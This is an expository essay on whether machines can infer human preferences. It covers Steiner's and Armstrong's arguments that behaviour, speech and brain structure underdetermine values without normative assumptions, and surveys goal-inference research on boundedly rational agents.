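Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *The AI is the model* (2019) that a person has no "One True Utility Function" for a machine to find. The machine's most accurate model of the world might contain only atoms. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, the machine needs a more abstract description, in which "Charlie", "go" and "gym" mean roughly what they mean to him. Many such descriptions are possible, and none is uniquely correct.

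Steiner had hoped that the right model of human beings would learn their values just by being trained to predict them, but he came to doubt this because both rigid and flexible models have problems. A rigid model that assumes perfect rationality implies that people who drive without seat belts value doing so. A model that allows for laziness and bias can avoid this implication, but its flexibility also lets it fit the data in ways nobody intended. Steiner suspected that any model flexible enough to learn human values could also predict people without representing them as we do. If so, we would have to train it specifically to represent them that way.

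He suspects this but hasn't proved it, and his claim is about what a model *could* do. A model with limited computing power may still represent desires as a shortcut, as Wentworth expects. Steiner argues that accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee this, or that the model's version of desires would match ours.

### Asking Joan

The easiest way to find out whether Joan likes tea is to ask her. Dennett calls people's freely given word "the very best of evidence" of what they want.

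Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, answers that speech is only more behaviour to an observer without normative assumptions. If Joan says that she loves tea, the observer can treat this as part of her routine, or as something she does while wanting the opposite. Giving the observer every psychology paper ever written doesn't help, because it can treat them all as words chosen for their effect, as we treat a dishonest politician's speech.

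Armstrong thinks a few labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", might give a machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It could then use what people say and write as information about their desires. But preferences and biases may be too entangled for a few examples to separate them. He argues that anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles some other biases. Today's language models readily classify anchoring as a bias and a liking for tea as a preference, which is some evidence that the two can be separated in familiar cases.

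One reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Adam smokes after supper but might approve of someone hiding his cigarettes. If his desires are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but assuming that his desires are the same is itself a normative assumption.

### Alice's poker hand

Looking inside a person's head might seem more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

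She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two desires are opposites here, but either would make it rational for her to call, given what she believes. If we could read her thoughts like a computer program, we could see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, and so tell whether she wanted to win or lose.

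That works only if we know which part of the program stands for the cards. In a companion post, also called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that even a complete wiring diagram of the brain would lack labels such as "belief" and "preference". We could add rules for assigning the labels, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. With enough rules, few assignments would fit, but the rules would again be assumptions we brought to the diagram.

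This is a weaker obstacle than the original theorem. Hardly anyone would reject the rule about slow change, and it would be hard to describe a brain as following a fixed routine if it compared the expected taste of two drinks before choosing. The difficult cases would be those in which more than one thing in the brain could be called the desire. If wanting and liking depend on different processes, as the research Sotala cites suggests, Joan's brain might show a strong wanting for tea and very little liking, and we couldn't use more detailed scans to decide which of them to count as her desire.

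### How people manage

People judge one another's desires every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to human observers too.

These assumptions must allow for people failing to get what they want. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a character in a maze try to collect one of three gems. In some animations, the character used its keys too early and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. An observer who assumed that the character always got what it wanted would have to conclude that it didn't want that gem.

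Computers can also make such inferences. The program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planning only a limited distance ahead and sometimes failing. It inferred real people's goals well without being given a description of how they planned. But it only had to select from a short list of goals, which didn't include wanting to fail.

Another approach is to learn how people plan from cases in which we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a 2019 method that does this using examples with known reward functions. The paper also warns that inferred rewards can be badly wrong if the assumed model of planning is slightly wrong. For people, the known cases might be games with cash prizes, but a researcher would have to assume that the players wanted the cash and made the same sorts of mistakes elsewhere.

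Joan's colleagues rely on a short list of goals too. None of them would think that she has been trying for years to avoid tea. They may still disagree about whether she prefers tea or just drinks it out of habit.
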